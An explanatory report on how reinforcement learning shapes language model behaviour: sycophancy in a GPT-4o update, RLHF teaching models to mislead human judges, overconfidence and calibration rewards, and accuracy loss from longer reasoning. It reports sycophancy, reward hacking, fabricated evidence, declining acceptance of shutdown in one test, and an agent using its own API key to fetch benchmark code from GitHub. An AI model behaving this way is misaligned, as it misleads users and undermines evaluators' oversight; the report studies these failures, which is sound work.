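On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. In an example Lambert gives, a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

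Training can start to favor flattery without anyone deciding to reward it. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply has the higher total, 0.76 to 0.66. If they make up 50%, the flattering reply has the higher total, 0.75 to 0.70, so training favors flattery even though neither reply's individual scores have changed.

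OpenAI's offline tests, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. Its A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new model, also looked good. But the A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Thumbs ratings were also part of the new reward, so a model that had learned to get approval could be expected to do well. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

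Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But The Decoder, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's behavior found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. It also reports that this version had won the A/B tests because users returned more often. In both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B tests than to its testers.

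OpenAI recognized the problem after monitoring the release, including user feedback, for two days. It changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and started restoring the previous version the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*).

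OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with honesty, reliability or personality block a release even when its metrics are good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early.

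Of the four cases, this is the only one from a widely used product, and it has the least published data. Neither post gives a figure for how much the flattery increased or describes an experiment that isolates the effect of the new reward. OpenAI presented its explanation of the cause as an early assessment.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Training can make it harder for human judges to guard against a flawed reward. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two models of about 7 billion parameters. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

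For the reading questions, the reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on general chat preferences and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, a solution earned the reward if it passed the problem's two easiest tests, out of 34 on average. This rule imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and the students had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model they were judging. The last two columns cover only questions that both versions got wrong:

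| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose, but correctness barely improved. With the general reward model, correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to a reading of the results in *The Policy Cliff* (2025). The evaluators had not become careless, since readers used their full three minutes with both versions and the students spent slightly longer on programs written after RL.

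Wrong answers became harder to catch after RL. The reading model made up evidence both before and after RL, but afterward the fabricated evidence was more convincing and the model's arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Faulty programs became harder to read, and some passed every test that an evaluator wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model got more answers right and misled people far less often.

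### What later work found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code and found serious problems in the reading experiment. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could not check an answer against it. The language model saw only the first few hundred tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 89% of these shortened passages did not contain enough information to settle the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to be persuasive.

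A rerun of the training with the general reward model gave both models the full passages. It also used Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, instead of Llama 2, and prompts that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the passages shortened again and the other changes kept, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The shortened passages therefore explain why accuracy didn't improve in the original run, but its decline also depended on the older model or the prompts.

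Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, retrain with the task-specific reward model, or retrain on the programming task. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues replied that many developers truncate texts this way, and that they had deliberately hidden the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to read everything.

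The human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers after this training. But the reading experiment applies to training where the reward is assigned without any way to check the facts, so it is weak evidence of how often well-run training misleads people. The programming result is better evidence because the model received most of those problems in full.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern after RLHF. More than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%, but in a marketplace test, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and technically true but misleading statements all became more common.

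### What the cases share, and where they differ

In every case, the reward left out or underweighted the quality that suffered. The legal reward ignored correctness, and the small reward models could not verify facts. At OpenAI, user approval may have outweighed the signal that discouraged flattery. In the reading experiment, the reward models could not check the passage.

The checks that failed shared a weakness with the reward. The lawyerliness score rose with length, OpenAI's trial measured approval, and the programming evaluators relied on simple tests much like those used for the reward. Wen and colleagues found that their two-test reward agreed with a human evaluator almost as well as two evaluators agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63), so it closely imitated human judgment, including its blind spots. Answer keys, full sets of program tests and questions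 about nonexistent things worked better because they used information that the reward lacked.

Only the legal run had a large fall in its main measure of quality, and cut-off answers may account for much of it. In the rent-seeking study, average quality stopped improving while factual accuracy fell. In the experiment with human evaluators, the model's accuracy changed little, but people became worse at judging it. For GPT-4o, there is no public measurement to compare.

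*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts such failures by what the model exploits, in this order: surface features such as length and flattery, faked reasoning, the evaluator's blind spots, and the test environment. The survey argues that models move up this scale as optimization gets stronger. The four cases described here cannot be used to test that claim, because they differ in model, task and reward as well as in the amount of training.

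## Does reinforcement learning make models overconfident?

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after the later stages of training. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but it was clearly less so after RL. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the report's two calibration plots as evidence that base models are often calibrated and that later training can undo this.

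In experiments since GPT-4, RL has consistently made models more confident, but whether calibration gets worse depends on how confidence is measured and how closely the test questions resemble the training questions.

### Why pretraining favors calibration

In pretraining, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and A is right 70% of the time in cases the model cannot tell apart. The average loss is 0.76 if the model gives A a probability of 90%, and 0.61, the lowest possible value, if it gives A 70%. Overconfidence raises the loss, so more pretraining tends to remove it.

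A model can be calibrated in this way and still make errors. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, a calibrated base model spreads its probability over the whole year, and the date it picks is almost always wrong. Kalai and colleagues proved that for arbitrary facts like these, a calibrated base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

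A model can become more useful even as its token probabilities become less well calibrated, for example when it learns to say "I don't know" instead of guessing.

### When guessing pays

A reward that gives nothing for "I don't know" favors guessing, and many benchmarks create the same incentive. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. A developer who picks the model version with the highest benchmark score will therefore tend to pick one that guesses, even if no stage of training rewarded guessing directly.

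*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*), then an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of

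$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when *p* is above *t*. The developer can therefore choose the confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile:

| Confidence needed (*t*) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but still answered too often. Kalai and colleagues report that all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, while a program that declined every question would have scored zero. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means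 that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right.

A simple remedy was to have each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. With the penalty stated, this raised every model's score. Under ordinary scoring, it reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. The experiment shows that these four models answered too readily, but it can't show that RL was the cause, because it included no earlier checkpoints.

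### From guessing to certainty

A model could guess without being overconfident, for example by attaching a confidence of only 30% to its answer. But rewarding correctness raises the probability of the guess itself.

Take the question where A is right 70% of the time. If the model answers A with probability *x* and B otherwise, its expected reward is

$$0.7x+0.3(1-x)=0.3+0.4x$$

The reward keeps rising until *x*, the probability of answering A, reaches 1. The best strategy is therefore to answer A every time, even though A is right only 70% of the time. Pretraining would have kept the probability at 70%. A KL penalty limits the shift. With a weight of 0.2 and a starting probability of 70%, the optimum is about 95%. The main experiments used no KL penalty, so they may show more overconfidence than a run with one would.

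Correctness rewards force a model to concentrate its probability only when some responses are more likely to be right than others, which is also when calibration matters. Ma and colleagues offer a proof that these rewards always concentrate all probability on a single response, but their own appendix shows that if several responses are certain to be right, any mixture of them earns the full reward.

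A model that concentrates on one answer can miss others when a question has several good ones. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to list three different diagnoses for a patient and rewarded each one that was right. These lists covered more of the correct diagnoses than three separate answers from a model trained with the usual reward (0.79 against 0.62 on their measure). But the first diagnosis on the list was right only 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the model trained with the usual reward.

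### Confidence rose, but calibration error often fell

Ma and colleagues measured Qwen3-8B's confidence on AIME 2024 during RL training, using token probabilities. Over about 120 training steps, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the standard deviation across answers fell from about 0.08 to 0.03.

To measure overconfidence, the researchers used positive calibration error (PCE), which is ECE with only those bins counted where confidence exceeds accuracy. These are the averages over five mathematics tests:

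| | Token probability, before RL | After RL | Stated confidence, before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| PCE | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

The evidence for growing overconfidence is a rise in PCE from 0.312 to 0.362. But PCE fell when the model stated its confidence as a number, and ECE fell under both measures of confidence. ECE also fell in nine of ten comparisons with two other models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B.

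Expected calibration error (ECE) can fall even as a model becomes more confident in its wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and 50 are right. After training, it gives all 100 at 95% confidence and 70 are right. ECE drops from 0.30 to 0.25 because accuracy rose more than confidence, but the model now gives its remaining wrong answers at 95% confidence instead of 80%.

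PCE is supposed to measure this, but by the printed formula it adds up only some of the terms in ECE, so it can never be larger than ECE. The reported PCE is 0.362 and the ECE is 0.248, so the two numbers cannot both follow the printed definitions, and the size of the increase is uncertain.

The drop in AUROC is more consistent. By both measures of confidence, the model got worse at giving higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. After RL, its stated confidence distinguished the two barely better than chance.

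Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested models on unfamiliar subjects as well. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, and another on mathematics. The reward covered only correctness and the format of the response. They then asked for a stated confidence:

| Training data | Test questions | Accuracy, before and after RL | ECE, before and after RL |
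|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Six other tests | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 |
| Mathematics | Five other tests | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 |

On the kind of question used in training, accuracy rose enough to shrink the gap. On other subjects, accuracy rose little and ECE got worse, probably because the models became more confident without knowing much more. For the model trained on HotpotQA, ECE after RL almost exactly equals the share of wrong answers, both on HotpotQA (0.37) and elsewhere (0.46). A model that reports near-certainty every time would produce this result.

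Part of this change may come from a difference in the prompts. The researchers told the base model to include its confidence, but got the RL model's confidence by adding an unfinished sentence about it after the model's answer. The RL model's token probabilities still contained some information about whether its answers were correct. On HotpotQA, these probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, while the model's stated confidence scored 0.50, which is no better than chance.

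### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues also argue that training an overconfident model for accuracy conflicts with calibrating it. Their proof considers a single question. Its two main assumptions are that the model's average confidence is above its accuracy and that the model tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Training for accuracy makes right answers more frequent, so average confidence rises, but calibration requires it to fall.

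The proof also assumes that each response has a fixed confidence. This is true of a number written in the response but not of token probabilities, which change during training. The proof further assumes that the accuracy this confidence must match stays constant, although training raises it.

That last condition makes a big difference. Suppose a model has 90% confidence in its right answers and 80% in its wrong ones, and half its answers are right. Its average confidence is 85%, which is 35 points above its accuracy. If training turns another tenth of all its answers from wrong to right, average confidence rises to 86%, but accuracy rises to 60%, so the gap shrinks to 26 points. Confidence was already too high and rose further, as the proof says, but calibration improved because accuracy rose more. The proof therefore identifies an upward pressure on confidence, but it does not show that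 higher accuracy must worsen calibration.

### Paying for well-calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that confidence counts. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model gives an answer and then a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty, the squared difference between *q* and that outcome. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

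$$p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr]=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p*, so stating the true probability gives the highest expected reward, *p*². An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36 at 60% confidence, but only 0.20 at 100% confidence. Since *p*² grows with *p*, the answer most likely to be right still has the highest expected reward.

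On HotpotQA, models trained with RLCR had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary RL, and accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0%. On mathematics, ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with ordinary RL, and accuracy was nearly equal. On unfamiliar subjects, RLCR's ECE was about half that of ordinary RL but still high, at 0.21 for the model trained on HotpotQA and 0.25 for the model trained on mathematics.

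RLCR models also write an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a confidence, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary RL model for the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and train a separate one to predict whether the original model's answers are right. Damani and colleagues did this with a second 7-billion-parameter model, which brought ECE on HotpotQA down to 0.07 but left it at 0.24 on other subjects. Ma and colleagues used a much smaller predictor whose only input was token probabilities, and it did not improve average ECE.

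### Training the answer and the confidence separately

Ma and colleagues propose a remedy called DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization). It applies the reward for correctness only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and a separate reward only to the tokens that state the confidence.

The model answers each training question eight times. The confidence reward sets a target for the confidence stated with each answer, halfway between the share of the eight answers that are right and the outcome of that answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If six of the eight are right, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. The further the stated confidence is from its target, the lower the reward.

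Over the five mathematics tests, ECE was 0.435 before any RL, 0.372 after ordinary RL and 0.128 after DCPO. The improvement due to the new method is therefore somewhat smaller than the full drop from 0.435 to 0.128. Average accuracy with DCPO was 60.8%, about the same as with ordinary RL. Removing the separation but keeping the confidence reward raised ECE to 0.258 and lowered accuracy to 57.3%, which is better evidence than the proof that the two goals interfere with each other.

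The confidence reward has a theoretical weakness. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that it is not a proper scoring rule, which means that stating the true probability does not always give the best expected score. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time and cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The target is then 0.8 for the right answers and 0.3 for the wrong ones. Because the reward depends on the absolute distance between the stated confidence and the target, the model scores best by stating the more frequent target, 0.8, rather than the true 0.6.

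### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

Damani and colleagues found that RLCR reduced accuracy by less than a percentage point on the kind of question used in training. Ma and colleagues found a larger drop, with RLCR averaging 56.5% accuracy in their tests, compared with 60.4% for ordinary RL and 60.8% for DCPO.

Much of that difference may come from the format of the answers. When the model trained with ordinary RL also had to state a confidence, its accuracy was 57.4%, less than a point above RLCR. In that comparison, RLCR did better on three of the five tests and worse on AIME 2024 and 2025, which have 30 problems each, so its 7-point deficit on AIME 2024 is about two problems. But Qwen3-14B lost between 2.4 and 6.7 points on every test, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

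Tan and colleagues compared many reward schemes in July 2026. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a version of HotpotQA with some passages missing and on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems:

| Test | Correctness only | RLCR's reward | Brier penalty doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
| HotpotQA, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% |
| HotpotQA, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% |
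| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath, medium | 39.4% | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% |

With four more sets of questions included, RLCR's reward gave lower accuracy than the correctness reward on nine of the ten sets, by at most about two points. The largest losses were on DeepMath. Together with the AIME results, this suggests that RLCR's reward lowers accuracy slightly, and more so on harder mathematics.

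The reward formula may explain this. At a stated confidence *q*, a right answer earns 2*q* more than a wrong one. At 10% confidence, the difference is only 0.2, compared with 1 under the ordinary reward. A model that correctly reports low confidence on hard problems therefore has a weaker incentive to solve them. The proof that RLCR favors the answer most likely to be right doesn't cover how quickly training reaches that result.

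Doubling the Brier penalty did much more harm. With the penalty multiplied by *k*, a well-calibrated answer earns

$$p-k\,p(1-p)$$

For *k* = 2, the expected reward is negative whenever *p* is below one half, so the model can do better by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which scores 0. On HotpotQA, the relative loss was greatest on the hard questions, where *p* is most often below one half. On DeepMath, the model stopped giving right answers altogether. RLCR uses *k* = 1, the largest weight at which a deliberate error never scores higher than trying to answer correctly.

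Another reward scheme, which penalizes overconfidence more heavily, also never rewards deliberate errors, but it reduced accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions from 53% to 33%. Developers therefore need to check accuracy as well as calibration after changing the reward, especially on hard questions. These experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and nobody has published the same comparison for a leading model.

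### How often released models decline to answer

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reports both accuracy and a hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right, including those it declined to answer. According to the blog Live in the Future, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had the highest accuracy recorded up to then, 57%, and a hallucination rate of nearly 90%.

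Of every 100 questions, the model got 57 right and about 38 wrong, and declined about 5. About 40% of the answers it attempted were therefore wrong, not nine in ten. With a penalty of 1 point for each error, it would score 19 out of 100, and with a penalty of 3, about −57.

The hallucination rate can also make two models look more different than they are. Suppose another model gets 30 questions right, gets 35 wrong and declines to answer 35. Its hallucination rate is only 50%, yet it gives nearly as many wrong answers as GPT-5.5 and far fewer right ones. The rate measures how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, so it is a poor guide to how many false statements a user will see.

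A released model's guessing rate doesn't show the effect of RL, because it reflects every stage of training, what the model knows, and the instructions it receives. A high rate is consistent with the explanation that training rewards guessing, but the model might have guessed just as often before RL. The rate doesn't measure calibration either, because the test records whether the model answered, not how confident it was. Isolating the effect of RL would require comparing checkpoints from before and after that stage, as in the Tülu 3 comparison.

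## When do models answer worse after reasoning for longer?

Longer reasoning usually improves accuracy on problems that take many steps, such as competition mathematics, hard programming tasks and abstract puzzles. Two of Anthropic's 2026 models show the usual pattern across its five effort settings:

| Test | Model | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierBench (hard technical tasks) | Opus 5 | 25% | – | 39% | 44.4% | 43% |
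| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 48.4% | 53.2% | 55.4% | 54.7% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | Opus 5 | – | 24% | – | – | 26% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Opus 5 | – | – | 88.3% | – | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (easier puzzles) | Opus 5 | – | – | 97.5% | – | 97.5% |

The Opus 5 scores come from Anthropic and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the Opus 4.7 scores from the website All Things How. Where every setting has a score, most of the gain comes before the top setting. The two drops at "max" are small. Anthropic treats the drop on FrontierBench as noise, and the 0.7-point drop on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions, could also be chance.

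On GDPval-AA, which compares professional work such as documents and spreadsheets, Opus 5 was still improving at the highest effort setting. Its rating was 34 points higher at "max" than at "xhigh", equivalent to "max" winning about 55% of direct comparisons between the two. It used a third more output tokens at "max".

A model can also use more computation by drawing several complete answers and voting among them, or by searching over partial solutions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes these methods from one long line of reasoning because the three fail in different ways. The declines below all occur when a single attempt goes on for longer.

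### Tasks designed to make longer reasoning fail

Gema and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning led to worse answers in nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all of which newer models have since overtaken. In the controlled setup, one of two they used, they asked for more or less reasoning with a token budget and keywords from "don't think" to "ultrathink". For OpenAI's models, they used the low, medium and high reasoning settings instead.

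In the natural setup, the model answered each question five times, with no mention of length in the prompt. The responses to each question were ranked from shortest to longest, and accuracy was compared at each rank. Every question supplies one response to each rank, so the longest responses can't look worse merely because they came from harder questions.

The simplest task was counting two things. In one question, a person has an apple and an orange of unknown varieties, and a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a navel orange. The model has to say how many fruits the person has.

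The answer is two, because the 61% concerns only the varieties and the count is the same whichever they are: 0.61 × 2 + 0.39 × 2 = 2. A model that only multiplies 0.61 by 2 gets 1.22, which isn't a meaningful count. In the reasoning that Gema and colleagues read, models typically started with the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, then returned to the details and got the question wrong.

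The researchers wrote 2,500 questions with one to five mathematical distractors like this one, and another 2,500 with snippets of Python code as distractors. With little or no reasoning, the models were almost always right on the mathematical version. Here is what happened as three of them reasoned for longer:

| Distractors | Setup | Claude Opus 4 | DeepSeek R1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | Controlled | Nearly 100% → 85–90% | No clear change | Stable |
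| Mathematical | Natural | Similar drop | 70% → 30% with five distractors | Roughly stable |
| Python code | Controlled | Nearly 100% → about 80% | No clear change | Improved |
| Python code | Natural | Smaller drop | Stable | Improved with one distractor, noisy with more |

R1's collapse appeared only in the natural setup, so a developer who tested R1 by changing the requested reasoning budget would have missed it. o3 may have stayed steady partly because it wrote less reasoning on the mathematical version than the other two models did.

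But o3 had trouble with questions that resembled famous problems. One question, modeled on the birthday paradox, mentions a room of *n* people and a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models often recognized the paradox and began to solve it. Google DeepMind had put a question of this kind on a recruitment page to screen out applicants who used language models.

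Adding distractors to these questions made o3 more accurate. Gema and colleagues think the extra sentences hid the resemblance and led o3 to focus on the trivial question it had actually been asked. Claude Opus 4 and R1 also did worse on these questions as they reasoned for longer.

### Guessing grades and solving logic puzzles

The second kind of task, which was closer to ordinary work, was to predict 500 students' grades, on a scale from 0 to 10, from details such as sleep, study time and stress. Study time was by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades.

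When predicting grades without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study time. As it reasoned for longer, its predictions followed sleep and stress more closely, and its error grew. This could be because longer reasoning lets a model come up with more plausible explanations, such as stress affecting grades, without any data to test them against.

Results varied a lot between models. In the controlled setup, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and o3-mini consistently got worse, while Qwen3-32B improved. In the natural setup, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly declined.

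Giving the models 8 or 16 example students with known grades reduced every model's error, and in the controlled setup eight of the nine then did about equally well at every reasoning length. Their reasoning shows that the examples helped because the models looked for the most similar students and based their predictions on those.

The third task was 200 zebra puzzles, which are logic puzzles where the solver uses a list of clues to work out who has which job, house or pet. The largest puzzles have an 8 × 8 grid. Filling in all 64 cells at about 100 tokens each takes roughly 6,400 tokens, and the models could use 16,000, so they had enough room to finish.

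In the natural setup, longer responses were less accurate for all nine models. In their shortest responses, models worked through the clues in order, while in their longest they tried one hypothesis after another and kept doubting deductions they had already made. Asking models to reason for longer did not consistently lower accuracy. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as its reasoning budget grew, and o3 improved on the largest puzzles, which were also the only ones without distracting clues.

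The difference between the two setups affects what the puzzles can prove. A model may write a long response because its reasoning has already gone wrong, in which case cutting the response short wouldn't have made the answer correct.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, so we can't use their results to estimate how common such failures are. Standard arithmetic benchmarks and most of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks showed little or no decline. In a separate test, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's responses that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% with longer reasoning, while o3's share rose from 72% to 76%.

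### Abandoning a right answer

Counting puzzles with planted distractions are unusual, so it matters whether longer reasoning also does harm on ordinary mathematics. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested two open models with 32 billion parameters, R1-32B and s1-32B, at reasoning budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model began to finish early, they added "Wait" to keep it going, and when it reached the budget, they made it answer.

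On 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, R1-32B's accuracy rose from 28% with a budget of 500 tokens to 54% with 8,000. Doubling the budget to 16,000 added only about one point, and accuracy was slightly lower there than at 12,000. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, accuracy peaked at about 10,000 tokens.

Zhou and colleagues also tracked how individual answers changed as the token budget grew. Changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong until about 7,000 tokens, after which the reverse was true. They read 80 cases in which R1-32B had abandoned a right answer. In 54 of them, it had explicitly reconsidered the answer and rejected it. In 16, it had tried another method and made a mistake, and in the other 10, the output had deteriorated.

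The exact figures deserve little weight. The score from one deterministic run on 60 problems can only change in steps of 1.7 points, yet the reported drop from the peak is 0.9 points, or about half a problem. The tally of changed answers is also inconsistent. It is supposed to cover all changes from a given budget onward, so it should shrink as that budget rises, but the number of correct answers that were abandoned grows from 31 to 83.

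The general finding that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy is more credible, because other researchers have seen it. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes how accuracy first rises as the model is forced to reason for longer, then falls as the model becomes unstable and repeats itself. It also cites earlier work in which DeepSeek-R1 found the right answer, abandoned it, and reasoned at greater length to a wrong one.

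### Maximum effort on current models

Effort settings in current models can change more than the length of the reasoning. In Anthropic's coding agent, the setting also affects how many files the model reads, how much it checks its work, and how far it continues before returning to the user (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*). Hallie adds that Anthropic's staff watch for overthinking during training because it "degrades effectiveness".

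Anthropic advises users that more effort generally helps on hard problems, up to a point. Its *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) describes the model as "less capable on harder tasks" at low and medium effort. It recommends "xhigh" for most coding and reserves "max" for genuinely hard problems, because "max" "shows diminishing returns and is more prone to overthinking".

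Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, compared default and higher effort on models from several companies. Each model had three attempts at each of 20 tickets, or requests for new features, in an existing web application called Fizzy. That makes 60 runs per setting:

| Model | Change in setting | Runs solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium → max | 35% → 53% | $150 → $398 |
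| GPT-5.6 Luna | Medium → max | 0% → 27% | $1.69 → $29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium → max | 18% → 28% | $45 → $221 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Medium → max | 10% → 20% | $158 → $782 |
| Claude Opus 5 | High → max | 25% → 32% | $591 → $902 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | High → max | 12% → 17% | $23 → $33 |
| Grok 4.6 | High → extra high | 15% → 17% | $254 → $395 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | High → max | 32% → 32% | $548 → $1,146 |
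| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Medium → high | 28% → 23% | $175 → $191 |

Seven of the nine models improved, some by only a few runs. Fable 5.1 showed overthinking in the milder sense, where the extra work is wasted but does no harm. It solved as many runs as before and failed the same tickets on the same checks, but its median run time rose from 23 minutes to 45.

Gemini 3.8 Flash is the only model that got worse, but its result is weak evidence against longer reasoning. It solved 17 runs at medium effort and 14 at the higher setting, which produced only about 3% more reasoning per step. The three lost runs were on tickets it had solved in two of three attempts at medium effort, so its success on them already depended on chance.

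The top reasoning setting increased reasoning by very different amounts across models. It multiplied the reasoning per step by roughly three to eight for OpenAI's models, but added about 60% for Claude Opus 5 and about 25% for Grok 4.6. This may explain some of the difference in results between companies.

A higher score at higher effort can also be misleading. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash initially succeeded in 37% of its 60 runs at "max", which would have put it second. Kryukov and colleagues then found that in 22 of the runs it had used its own model's API key to call another model with web search, which it told to find Fizzy's code on GitHub. Those runs produced 14 of its 22 successes. After the team closed this loophole and reran the test, it succeeded in 17% of runs.

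### When extra work counts as an error

The clearest decline in a current model is on FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 programming tasks made by the company Cognition. Anthropic reports in the Claude Opus 5 system card that the model's best score on the 100 hardest tasks was 53.4%, at medium effort, and that its score declined at effort settings above "high".

FrontierCode tests both whether a model's code works and whether the project's maintainers would accept the change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some tasks limit which files the model may touch or how many lines it may alter. If the model breaks a limit that the maintainers consider essential, it scores zero on that task, even if its code works.

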